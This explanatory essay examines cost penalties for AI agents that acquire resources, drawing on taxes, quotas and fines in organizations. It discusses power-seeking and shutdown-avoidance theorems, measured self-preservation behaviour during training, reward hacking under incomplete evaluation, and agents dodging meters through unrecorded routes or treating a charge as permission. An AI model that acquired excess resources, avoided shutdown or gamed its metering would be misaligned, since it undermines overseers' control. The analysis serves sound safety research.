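# What taxes, budgets and quotas in organizations show about charging AI agents for acquiring resources

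## Charging an AI agent for what it acquires: the idea and its terms

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a system that works on a task by taking its own actions, such as running commands on a computer or buying things online. It acquires resources when it gains computing power, money, data, access rights or other means, whether or not the task needs them. A cost penalty is an amount that developers subtract from the agent's reward during training for each unit of a resource it acquires or uses. The penalty is one proposal for keeping agents from gathering more than the people around them would accept.

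Governments, economic planners and firms have long imposed similar charges and limits on people by taxing pollution, capping spending and rationing machine time. The people charged have often kept the resource and avoided the charge. This history is relevant to AI because a penalty in an agent's reward has the same components as a tax or a budget, although training selects behavior, whereas a manager reads the rules and responds to them.

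### How training scores an agent

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at tasks. It adjusts the system's policy, which is the learned mapping from situations to actions. Each complete attempt sampled from the policy is called a rollout. In a common design, the training program samples several rollouts of the same task and compares each score with the average of the others. It then makes the actions in better-than-average rollouts more likely and those in worse ones less likely.

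Suppose four rollouts score 9, 7, 4 and 4. The first beats the average of the other three by 4 points, so training pushes the policy hardest toward that rollout. Now suppose the first rollout used 6 units of computing power and the others used 1 each, and the developers charge 1 point per unit. The scores become 3, 6, 3 and 3. The second rollout is now the only one above average, so training moves the policy toward it instead. *ActICL* (2026), a method for training agents to collect worked examples before they answer a question, makes this kind of comparison. It subtracts points for the text the agent collects and for the process of collecting it, so the shorter of two equally helpful searches scores higher.

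Without a charge, the same procedure favors acquisition whenever acquisition raises the task score. For example, *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trains agents to use software tools and rewards a rollout for containing the tool calls that a correct solution needs. Extra calls can only improve the odds of a match, so the reward alone encourages agents to make too many, and the method adds a penalty for the excess. *LightSearcher* (2025) describes how agents trained to search for answers also make needless searches in pursuit of accuracy.

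### Why more resources usually help

The drift has a simple mathematical explanation. If an agent gains new options while the old ones stay available at the same value and no extra cost, the best result it can reach cannot get worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this result, but also states that more is not always better, because real acquisition takes time, changes the surroundings and may provoke a response.

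In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define the power of a situation as roughly the best score an agent could reach from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. They prove that in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. The core of the proof is a counting argument. If going left leads to one final outcome and going right leads to a choice between two, there are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three outcomes, and going right is best in four of them. Shutdown is usually a situation with a single outcome, so most reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal.

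Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will accumulate resources when they give nearly full weight to the distant future. Their theorems do not prove this, and they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli showed, without assuming optimality, that the tendency appears in many kinds of decision procedure, provided that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect the procedure toward different goals.

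Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these results fall well short of showing that AI agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power. One of his objections is that the theorems concern shutdown, and that preferring to keep options open does not imply taking everything within reach. In another, he imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The counting argument then favors entering the network, so either the danger has an easy fix or counting options is a poor guide to what an agent will do. His last objection, which seems to me the most serious for forecasts about trained systems, is that shuffling rewards among outcomes tells us little about which goals a training process is likely to produce.

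Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals will almost surely choose the more powerful of two positions if that position widens its possibilities in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power might. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so nobody can rank the options by power without knowing the agent's goals. He expects the idea that agents seek power to predict more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power.

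Measurements on trained models are also mixed. Alparslan (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think at successive points during reinforcement learning, using a benchmark for behavior such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. The rate of such behavior rose from 25.0% before reinforcement learning to 46.1% near step 200, then fell to 11.8% at the end. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily increases such behavior, but the result covers one model family and one benchmark, and the judges who labeled the behavior agreed only moderately. The case for a cost penalty depends on a much weaker premise, that extra resources often raise an agent's score on its task.

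### Externalities and Pigou's remedy

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the one who acts. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives the standard example of a polluter who weighs the costs and profits of production but not the harm to people living near the smokestack, and so produces too much. The British economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, gave other examples, such as the landowner whose game preserve sends rabbits onto a neighbor's land and the motorist who wears out the road. He called these harms "uncharged disservices" and proposed that the state use taxes to correct them and subsidies to correct uncharged benefits.

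A Pigouvian price is a charge on an activity equal to the harm it does to others, so that whoever decides on the activity bears its full cost. The main alternative is to let the affected parties bargain, which, as the economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960, can sometimes produce a good outcome. Helbling notes that bargaining requires clear property rights, low negotiation costs and good information on both sides. Those conditions rarely hold between an AI agent in training and the people it may later affect.

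The AI version of Pigou's remedy fits on one line:

reward = task value − price × metered units

The meter is whatever records the quantity that the developers charge for, such as a counter of tool calls, a bill for computing time, or a log of permissions. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) describes a simple case, an agent that turns a solar panel toward the sun. The agent's own computation uses electricity, so its reward is the energy gathered minus the energy spent on computing. Because both terms are amounts of energy, nobody has to choose how to weight them. Access rights have no natural unit in common with task performance, so *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) sets the weights by hand: it gives weights of 0.60 and 0.20 to two measures of task performance and subtracts 0.20 times a measure of excess access.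 Some additions to a reward speed up learning without changing which policy is best. This penalty deliberately lacks that guarantee, because its purpose is to make a policy with less access score best.

### A worked example

Suppose the value of a task is 10 times the square root of the units an agent uses, so each unit adds less value than the one before. Each unit costs the agent 1 and harms others by 1. The table shows the results at different levels of use, where net social value is task value minus the agent's cost and the harm to others.

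| Units used | Task value | Agent's own cost | Harm to others | Reward without charge | Reward with a charge of 1 | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| 6.25 | 25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 40 | 16 | 16 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

An agent gains from another unit as long as the unit adds more value than it costs. With q units in use, value rises at a rate of 5/√q per unit. Without a charge, each unit costs the agent 1, so it gains from adding units until q = 25. At that level, the harm to others cancels the agent's entire gain. A charge of 1 per unit raises the agent's cost to 2 per unit and lowers its best level of use to 6.25. The last two columns of the table are identical, so the level of use that maximizes the agent's reward also maximizes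 the net value to everyone, which is the purpose of a Pigouvian price.

The result depends on four assumptions. The meter has to be accurate. If it records only half the units, the agent faces an effective price of 0.5, uses about 11.1 units and leaves a net value of 11.1. The price also has to equal the harm, though moderate errors lose little value in this example. A price of 2, twice the correct one, also gives a net value of 11.1, and a price of 3 still gives about 9.4.

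A cheaper unmetered substitute does more damage. Suppose the agent can get the same resource by an unrecorded route that costs it 1.5 per unit and harms others as much. With the charge, the recorded route costs 2 per unit, so the agent switches entirely. It uses 11.1 units, the net value falls to about 5.6, and the meter records zero. The choice of what to count can create or remove such a route. *Synthesize and Reward* counts individual tool calls, even when an agent makes several in a single step. A meter that counted only steps would not charge for the extra calls.

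The last assumption is that the rule is fixed and the agent cannot influence it. Many schemes charge only for use above a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the scheme or of what the task requires. *Synthesize and Reward* sets its allowance from a known correct solution, giving six calls to a task that needs four. *LightSearcher* takes its baseline from the agent's own record, using the fewest searches in any rollout that answered the question well enough. This kind of baseline changes with the agent's behavior. In the worked example, a free allowance of 10 units would lead the agent to use exactly 10, for a net value of 11.6. If the agent could raise the allowance to 25 through its past use, the charge would have no effect.

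A quota, a fixed limit on quantity, can achieve the same net value as a price when the designer knows both the value and the harm of the agent's resource use. An agent capped at 6.25 units will use all of them, because its uncharged reward keeps rising until 25. The net value is again 12.5, but the agent's reward is 18.75 under the quota and 12.5 under the price. Developers can also combine the two, as *ActICL* does by setting a resource budget for each rollout and charging for what the agent uses within it. Price and quota can produce different results when the designer is unsure of the value or the harm, a problem familiar to firms that ration computing.

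### Taxes on AI companies and fees between agents

Two other proposals use Pigou's name and concern AI, but they act on different parties. The first is a tax on the companies that build or run AI systems. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, survey such taxes as answers to harms like higher electricity and water bills near data centers, and report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. They warn that AI-related use is hard to separate from other computing and that companies may move to places with lower taxes. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, discuss taxes on the number of computations and on the text that AI systems generate, but prefer a system in which a regulator limits the total and companies trade allowances. All these measures act on people's budgets. A taxed company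 may train smaller models or raise its prices, but its agents' rewards stay the same unless its developers change them.

The second proposal is a fee that agents pay in markets where they trade with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which personal assistants bid for the same hotel room and compensate each other in a special currency, which their owners might exchange for computing power. A related paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), suggests Pigouvian charges for such markets. In its main example, an agent fills a shared database with repetitive text, which makes searches slower and less accurate for every other agent. The database would therefore charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information. The paper also considers very small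 taxes on each interaction to discourage spam.

A market fee reduces an agent's balance while the agent works, whereas a cost penalty changes the scores its policy learns from. The fee therefore restrains only an agent whose policy already responds to prices, and the market's operator may have had no part in training that agent.

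## Yale's internal carbon charge and rubbish fees by the bag

Yale University has charged its own departments for their carbon emissions since 2017, and the city of Charlottesville, Virginia, began charging households for each bag of rubbish in 1992. Both charges put a price on something harmful and left people to decide how much of it to produce. A penalty for acquiring resources would likewise leave an AI agent to decide how much to acquire.

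### Yale's carbon charge

Yale began with a pilot from December 2015 to May 2016. According to The Electrochemical Society's *To Cut Power Use, Put a Price Tag on Carbon*, the university randomly assigned 20 buildings to four groups. One group paid nothing, and the other three paid $40 per ton of carbon dioxide from their energy use, the US government's estimate of the damage a ton does. The first of these three had to set aside 20% of the money for energy efficiency. In the second, the money went back to buildings that cut emissions at least 1% below their historical level. In the third, it went to buildings whose percentage cut beat the pilot's average.

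The buildings that faced a charge cut their energy use more than those that did not. Some managers turned the heat down by one degree Celsius or had people switch off lights, and others paid for occupancy sensors or LED bulbs. The pilot is weak evidence on which way of returning the money works best, because it had about five buildings in each group and six months of data. It also did not separate the effect of the price from the effects of greater awareness of energy use and competition between buildings, which the researchers credit too. The lead author, Kenneth Gillingham, called clear communication, including monthly progress reports, a key factor.

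In July 2017 Yale extended the charge to 259 buildings, which produced nearly 70% of the university's emissions. Yale Daily News reported that the price stayed at $40 and that the university pooled all the money and paid it back according to how each building's energy use compared with its own past. Buildings that did better on this measure than Yale as a whole gained money, and those that did worse lost money.

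The results were less clear once the charge covered 273 of Yale's 500 buildings. Energy use fell, but the program's director, Casey Pickett, said in the Yale Daily News article *Carbon Charge program set to fund climate initiatives* that the fall was not statistically significant enough to show that the charge had caused it. The charge may still have reduced energy use, but the extended program had no randomly chosen group of uncharged buildings for comparison. Yale had left out the other buildings because it had trouble tracking their energy use, which also made them a poor comparison.

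Pickett's own explanation was that individual units can make only limited changes to their buildings and large savings need central investments, such as converting a building to another fuel. Yale therefore stopped returning the money and began putting it into a central fund for such projects. The new charge was to start at $20 a ton in 2023 and reach $50 in 2025. Yale Daily News (2021) reported that it would pay for about 10% of the investment needed to eliminate emissions on campus.

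A penalty on an AI agent can likewise change only what the agent controls. Suppose the software around an agent sends it a long document at every step, whether or not it needs one, and the developers deduct 5 points from every rollout for the computing power this takes. Because training compares each rollout with the average of the others, the deduction cancels out and the policy does not change. The developers would have to fix the software themselves.

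### Rubbish by the bag in Charlottesville

On July 1, 1992, Charlottesville, a city of about 40,000 people, began requiring an 80-cent sticker on each 32-gallon bag or can of rubbish. Recycling remained free. Fullerton and Kinnaman (1994), in *Household Demand for Garbage and Recycling Collection*, weighed the rubbish and recycling of 75 households for four weeks before the fee began and four weeks after.

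| Average in the sample | Before the fee | After the fee | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish per person per week | 10.89 lb | 9.37 lb | −14% |
| Containers per person per week | 0.73 | 0.46 | −37% |
| Weight per container | 14.79 lb | 19.48 lb | +32% |
| Recycling per person per week | 3.69 lb | 4.27 lb | +16% |

The number of containers fell much more than the weight because households packed more into each one. People call this the "Seattle Stomp", after one of the first cities to charge by the bag. The collectors compact the rubbish anyway, so stomping lowered a household's bill without reducing the city's costs. Charging by weight would remove the incentive to stomp, but it requires scales on the trucks. When Seattle tried it, the scales were not sensitive enough to meet federal standards.

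Some of the reduction in rubbish came from illegal dumping. Households were unlikely to admit to this, so Fullerton and Kinnaman looked for it indirectly. Their questionnaire listed the legal ways to reduce rubbish, followed by "other". They suspected a household of dumping if it ticked "other" and put out no rubbish in the four weeks they measured after the fee began. Four households met both conditions. After allowing for extra recycling and composting, Fullerton and Kinnaman estimated that dumping by these four accounted for 28% of the whole sample's reduction in rubbish, compared with 38% for extra recycling. Without the questionnaire condition, there were seven suspect households and their share was 43%. The published version, *Household Responses to Pricing Garbage by the Bag* (Fullerton and Kinnaman, 1996), gives the range as 28% to 43%.

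An estimate based on four to seven households could be wrong in either direction. Some of those households may have found a legal way to produce no rubbish, and the test missed households that dumped only part of theirs. Only 97 of the 400 households invited agreed to take part, and people who planned to dump had good reason to refuse. But there were other signs of dumping. Major stores around the city put locks on their dumpsters, and over 40% of the households in the sample said they had seen more litter.

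Reports from other towns vary. Fullerton and Kinnaman cite interviews with officials in 14 communities that charged by the bag. Four reported significant problems with dumping, four reported minor ones and six reported none. A later inquiry by a researcher named Miranda found more trouble, with seven of the nine towns she examined in detail citing illegal dumping or burning, according to BioCycle. These reports give little indication of how much dumping occurred, so there is little basis for treating the Charlottesville percentages as typical.

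Dumping can also undo some of the good that a fee does. In Kinnaman and Fullerton's model of household choices, a higher bag fee can reduce a community's total recycling. The Charlottesville households that ticked "other" recycled less after the fee began, which may show how this happens, since a household that takes everything to someone else's dumpster has no reason to sort it.

Some towns include one bag a week in a flat charge and sell stickers only for additional bags. Fullerton and Kinnaman calculated that this would cut dumping in Charlottesville by 83%. But collected rubbish would fall by only 1.04 pounds per person per week instead of 1.52, because about a third of the households already produced one bag or less and would no longer save anything by producing less. A free allowance in an agent's penalty likewise removes both the reason to evade the charge on the first few units and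 the reason to economize on them.

Fullerton and Kinnaman estimated the fee's benefit at only $3.14 per person per year, assuming a full social cost of $1.03 per bag. After they allowed for dumping, the benefit exceeded the costs of running and enforcing the scheme if those costs were 5% of the price of a sticker, but not if they were 10%.

### Deposits and refunds

This led economists to the idea of charging people earlier, when they buy goods, and giving them a refund when they dispose of the waste properly. Deposits on bottles work this way. Suppose each dumped bag does $3 of harm and each collected bag costs society $1. The government adds $3 to the price of the goods that will fill one bag and pays back $2 when the household hands the bag to the collectors. A household that uses the collection service pays $1 in total, and one that dumps the bag pays $3. Each pays the full cost of what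 it does, and nobody has to catch the household that dumps. The government only needs to count what people buy and what they bring back, and people bring things back willingly because they are paid to.

An AI developer could likewise subtract points when an agent receives money, a rented machine or a password, and restore most of the points when the agent gives it back. The agent would not get points back for a resource that went missing, even if the developer never found out where it had gone.

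A deposit can be harder to collect from an agent than from someone buying bottles. Nearly all household goods pass through a shop, where the government can collect the deposit, but an agent may get computing power from a free online service or another agent without passing any such point. Deposits also suit machines and money better than information, because an agent can copy data or a password before returning it. The developer would have to cancel the password instead of accepting it back, and no equivalent step exists for data.

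### What an unmetered route costs

In the worked example in the previous section, a charge of 1 per unit was ideal until the agent found an equally harmful route that the meter did not record. The agent switched to that route, which eliminated more than half of the charge's benefit. The size of this loss depends on both the size of the charge and the cost of the route.

Suppose the unmetered route costs the agent 1.6 per unit, while the metered resource costs it 1 plus the charge. The table shows the results at different charges.

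| Charge per unit | Unmetered route at 1.6? | Units on the meter | Units really used | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 14.8 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 0.59 | Yes | 9.9 | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | No | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |

Even with the leak, a charge of 1 gives a better result than no charge, but a charge of 0.59 does about twice as well. Real use is almost the same under both charges. The lower one keeps the agent on the metered route, where a unit costs only 1 to supply, while the higher one drives it to a route that wastes another 0.6 per unit. The charge is only a number subtracted from the reward, but avoiding it uses up real resources, as stomping did in Charlottesville.

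When an unmetered route exists, the best price may therefore be lower than the harm. A developer who sees the metered quantity fall to zero should suspect that the price is too high and has pushed the agent to the unmetered route. The developer could instead make the unmetered route more expensive. In this example, the agent would not use that route at all if it cost more than 2 per unit.

### Rewarding what is measured

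In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described this problem in general terms with their multitask model. A worker divides limited attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the employer pays more for a measured task, the worker gives up more pay for each hour spent on an unmeasured one, and so spends fewer hours on it. For example, teachers who are paid for test scores may do less to encourage curiosity and good conduct, which the tests do not cover.

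An employer who needs both measured and unmeasured work should therefore pay less for the measured work than its value alone would justify. Sometimes a flat salary with no bonus is best. This result depends on the tasks competing for the worker's attention. If work on one task made the other easier, rewarding the first would help both. The lower charge in the table above follows the same logic, because the metered and unmetered routes are substitutes.

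Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted. Their argument has five assumptions:

- The quality of the agent's work has several aspects.
- The evaluation covers only some of them.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- That effort is limited.
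- Each new tool adds aspects of quality, one for the tool itself and others for its combinations with existing tools.

They suppose that the evaluation drives a share λ of the agent's behavior, and that the developers' real aims, which the agent has absorbed to some degree, drive the rest. If aspect i has true importance wᵢ and the evaluation gives it weight rᵢ, the agent acts as if its importance were:

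evaluated aspect: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unevaluated aspect: (1 − λ)wᵢ

The agent's weight on every unevaluated aspect shrinks by the same proportion, and its weight on every evaluated one gets something added. The agent therefore puts too little effort into what the developers do not evaluate. This first result holds under the assumptions, but it does not measure the loss. Suppose two aspects are equally important, each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, λ is 0.5, and only the first aspect is evaluated, at its true importance. An agent with 10 units of effort should divide them equally. It spends 8 on the first aspect and 2 on the second, which lowers the total value of its work by only about 5%.

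### Does the problem grow with the number of tools?

Wang and Huang's second result concerns agents with many tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If a fixed share of these pairs interact, the number of aspects of quality grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Developers' spending on evaluation usually grows more slowly, so the fraction of aspects they cover falls toward zero. Wang and Huang conclude that the severity of reward hacking grows without bound.

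Wang and Huang's assumptions imply their claim about coverage but not their claim about severity. They support the severity claim with their first result, which shows that incomplete coverage causes some distortion, not that less coverage always causes more. The table below shows a test of the severity claim in their own model, assuming that 10% of tool pairs interact, developers write one check per tool, and λ and the value of effort are as in the example above.

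| Tools | Aspects of quality | Share checked | Value lost if each check has its aspect's true weight | Value lost if the checks together have the weight of all aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 69% | 3.5% | 5% |
| 100 | 595 | 17% | 4.8% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 50,950 | 2% | 0.9% | 73% |

When each check has its true weight, the loss rises a little and then falls as coverage shrinks, because the few checked aspects cannot draw much effort away from thousands of others. The loss keeps growing only if developers also increase the reward for each check. The size of the loss therefore depends on how strongly training rewards the checks as well as on how much they cover.

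The assumption about tool pairs may also be wrong, because software designers try to limit how many parts depend on one another. If each new tool interacted with only five others, the aspects of quality and the work of checking them all would grow in proportion to the number of tools.

Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that developers could score the final result as a whole, which would cover every interaction at once. They reply that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback. But that score can still depend on many things. If an agent's program crashes because it passes one tool's output incorrectly to another, it fails the final test even though nobody wrote a check for that pair of tools. In Wang and Huang's own equations, a score that gave every aspect its true weight would cause no distortion.

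A score for the final result doesn't reflect behavior that leaves the result unchanged. An agent that collects ten unneeded passwords while reaching a correct answer scores as well as one that collects none. The argument is therefore stronger for acquiring resources than for the quality of the work, and each new tool may give agents another unmetered way to acquire them.

Wang and Huang propose, but do not run, an experiment that gives the same model more tools and checks whether the aspects of its work that nobody evaluates get worse. A similar test of a penalty on acquiring resources would add tools, keep the same meters, and count everything the agent acquired, whether metered or not.

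### The day-care fine

People in Charlottesville avoided the price, but parents at day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, paid a fine for coming late and came late more often. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private centers for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centers, which they had picked at random, began fining parents 10 shekels per child for being ten or more minutes late. The fine was less than $3, and less than the price of an hour's babysitting. Twelve weeks later, the centers dropped it.

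| Late arrivals per center per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that the small fine led parents to believe they faced no worse penalty, and they still believed this after it ended. Their contract had not mentioned lateness, so before the fine a parent who was often late might have feared a serious penalty, such as losing the child's place. The other is that the fine changed how parents saw lateness. They had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness and taken care not to abuse it, but once it had a price they felt free to buy as much as they liked.

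Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data cannot rule out either explanation. The first seems simpler, since a single change in belief explains both the rise and why it lasted. The second also requires assuming that people keep treating something as a commodity even when it is free again.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In remarks that Econlib quoted in 2005, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports a follow-up in ten centers, for which the original researchers recorded each family's lateness and arranged for Rubinstein to call the managers. Lateness again rose under a 10-shekel fine, and it rose further after the fine ended. The families that had been late most often at the start increased their lateness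 the most. This answers part of the criticism, although a replication by a different team would have been more convincing. Survey respondents who were asked to imagine the situation said they would be late less often under a fine, but what people say in a survey may differ from what they do.

A French city got the opposite result with real parents. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centers in January 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The city had first consulted parents and explained the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit all these features for the drop, but the city introduced them together and had no comparison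 group, so their separate effects are unknown. The threat of exclusion fits Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation, because parents in Asnières had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen.

### Could an agent read a small penalty as permission?

A penalty that only changes the training score gives an agent nothing to interpret. In the worked example, any charge, however small, reduces use of the metered resource. A small charge can still do harm if it replaces a stricter rule. Suppose developers used to give a score of zero to any rollout in which the agent took access it didn't need, and now they subtract 1 point instead. Training will then favor taking the access whenever it adds more than 1 point to the task score. This resembles what happened in Haifa, but the change in scoring is enough to explain it, even if the agent's beliefs about the rule stay the same.

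The parallel is closer when a language-model agent reads about the charge, for instance in its instructions. Such models learn from human writing, where a price usually means that something is for sale. An agent that would not have requested extra permissions might do so after reading that it will be charged a point for each one. The penalties in *ActICL* and *Synthesize and Reward* do not test this, because they were built to reduce waste through the score. Wang and Huang's model also leaves it out, since a charge there can change the agent's weights but not its idea of what is allowed.

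Experimenters could test this directly by giving the same agent three versions of its instructions: one that doesn't mention extra permissions, one that forbids them, and one that forbids them and lists a small charge for each. If the agent requested more permissions under the third version than under the second, it would be treating the charge as the parents in Haifa treated the fine. The experimenters could then remove the charge partway through a long task, keep the prohibition, and see whether the requests continued.

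## Year-end spending by United States federal agencies

Most US federal agencies lose any of their annual budget that they have not committed by September 30, when the government's financial year ends. This budget is a quota, unlike the charges at Yale and in Charlottesville, so each dollar within the limit is free to the agency. Developers impose a similar limit when they allow an AI agent a fixed number of tool calls for a task.

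### The surge in the last week

*Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) examined nearly all federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, 14.6 million in total, worth $2.6 trillion. If agencies spent at an even pace, they would commit 1.9% of the money each week. They committed 8.7% in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year.

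The surge was largest where agencies could choose when to buy. The last week accounted for 28.6% of spending on new buildings and 18.4% of spending on furniture, but only 0.7% of spending on fuel. This difference is partly because a year's budget can legally pay only for that year's genuine needs, so an agency cannot use leftover money to buy next year's fuel.

A former purchasing officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that every September 30 at 9 p.m. his time, he got a call from the East Coast, where the fiscal year had just ended. The caller wanted to know whether the officer could use some money in his remaining three hours. The contract data fit his account, since on the last day of the fiscal year, the share of annual spending that went to contracts under $100,000 was 75% higher in the Pacific time zone than in the Eastern one. There was no such difference for larger contracts,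 which need more oversight.

### The quality of year-end projects

Agencies can plan for leftover money, so a year-end surge in spending is not necessarily wasteful. To test for waste, Liebman and Mahoney used a government website's ratings, from 0 to 10, of 686 major information technology projects worth $130 billion. The overall rating is the average of a cost score, a schedule score and an evaluation by the agency's chief information officer, or the officer's evaluation alone if that is lower.

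| | Projects begun in the last week | Projects begun earlier in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on projects with ratings below 4 | 48.7% | 8.6% |
| Share of projects with ratings below 4 | 10.6% | 5.7% |

Liebman and Mahoney found that the odds of a lower rating were about 1.8 times as high for projects from the last week of the year. When they weighted projects by cost, the odds were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high, depending on which other factors they took into account. The weighted figures are higher because a few very large year-end projects had poor ratings. The study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2017, and the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017) gives the published estimate as at least 2.3 times.

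The result comes entirely from the officers' evaluations, which depend on their judgment. Cost and schedule scores did not differ significantly between last-week projects and other projects, but those scores are weak evidence because managers can reset a project's targets after missing them.

### Other explanations for the low ratings

The gap did not shrink when Liebman and Mahoney compared projects of similar type, age and agency, as it should have if the cause were agencies beginning riskier kinds of projects in September. The gap was also about the same for officers with more than three years at the agency and those with less. If officers were marking down projects because they remembered the September rush, the gap should have been larger for those who had been there long enough to remember it.

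The website also listed only active projects, so it left out some of the worst projects, which agencies had cancelled, and some of the best, which they had finished early. This probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. A statistical correction raised the estimated gap from 1.0 to 1.6 rating points, but the corrected figure was too imprecise to show a real difference.

Procrastination is a more serious rival explanation. Officials who plan badly may also leave their contracts until the last moment, and a later deadline would then only delay the same bad contracts. To test this, Liebman and Mahoney compared projects bought by the same office at different times of year. The gap remained about as large, but they could identify the office for only 275 projects, and the estimate weighted by spending was imprecise.

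This test counts against the idea that a few bad offices cause the problem. It does not rule out procrastination within every office, because year-end projects would also be worse than others from the same office if all officials put off difficult contracts and then rushed them. One sign of haste is that the share of all contracts that were open to competition but drew only one bid rose by 1.7 percentage points in the last week of the fiscal year, from a base of about 20%. Liebman and Mahoney cannot say how much of the drop in quality comes from haste and how much from choosing poor projects.

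### Why a careful agency ends up wasting money

Their model shows that the surge does not require careless officials. The year has two halves, and the agency learns how much it needs money in each half only when that half begins. Spending x is worth α × v(x), where α is the strength of the need and each additional dollar adds less value than the one before. With a budget of B, the agency chooses its first-half spending x₁ to maximize:

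α₁v(x₁) + the expected value of α₂v(B − x₁)

Suppose the budget is $200 million and each half of the year is equally likely to be quiet or busy. Spending $x million is worth $10√x million in a quiet half and $30√x million in a busy one. Each dollar would be worth $1 if the government used it elsewhere, so the agency should ideally spend $25 million in a quiet half and $225 million in a busy one.

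In the first half, the agency spends until another dollar is worth as much now as it expects a dollar to be worth in the second half. If the first half is quiet, it reaches that point at $40 million and saves $160 million in case the second half is busy. In the second half, the agency has nothing left to save for, so it spends the rest.

| First half | Spent ($ million) | Second half | Spent ($ million) | Value of the last dollar |
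|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 40 | Quiet | 160 | $0.40 |
| Quiet | 40 | Busy | 160 | $1.19 |
| Busy | 138 | Quiet | 62 | $0.64 |
| Busy | 138 | Busy | 62 | $1.91 |

On average, the agency spends $89 million in the first half of the year and $111 million in the second. A dollar produces $2.33 of value in the first half but $1.85 in the second. When the agency has few needs in the second half, the last dollar spent produces less than a dollar of value, which Liebman and Mahoney define as waste. The agency still spends it because leftover money is worth nothing to it.

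### Letting the Justice Department keep its money

If leftover money did not expire, an agency could save it for the next busy period. Since 1992, the Justice Department has been allowed to move unspent money, up to 4% of its annual revenue, into a fund for information technology and similar purchases. It can use the money for up to five years.

| Share of annual spending in the last week | Information technology | Everything else |
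|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

The department had the usual surge in its other spending but only a small one in information technology, so it is probably not just better managed than other agencies. There is much less evidence on quality. Only one of the department's 15 rated projects began in the last week, and it had the highest rating.

To estimate the benefit for government as a whole, Liebman and Mahoney fitted a monthly version of their model to the size of the surge and the drop in ratings. If agencies could keep all their unspent money, Congress could cut their budgets by 13% and get the same value. One extra month to spend old money would bring 41% of this gain, and four months would bring 90%. The new deadline would not cause another rush of the same size, because agencies would have their next budget by then and could use the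 old money first.

The 13% figure is based on the assumption that officials do not procrastinate. Liebman and Mahoney acknowledge that a deadline may also get delayed projects moving, which would offset part of the gain.

### Money that expires and budgets that shrink

A second reason for agencies to spend everything is the concern that Congress will take unspent money as a sign that they need less and cut their next budget. Chicago Booth Review (2013) and the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, both describe this concern. Cutting a budget because money went unspent is a form of the ratchet effect, better known from Soviet output targets.

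A longer deadline helps with money that expires, but an agency that fears a cut also needs a promise that saving won't shrink its next budget. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, agencies would save nothing if Congress cut their next budget by a dollar for every dollar saved. Splitting the savings would help only partly, because an agency that could keep 50 cents of each unspent dollar would still spend a dollar on something worth 60 cents.

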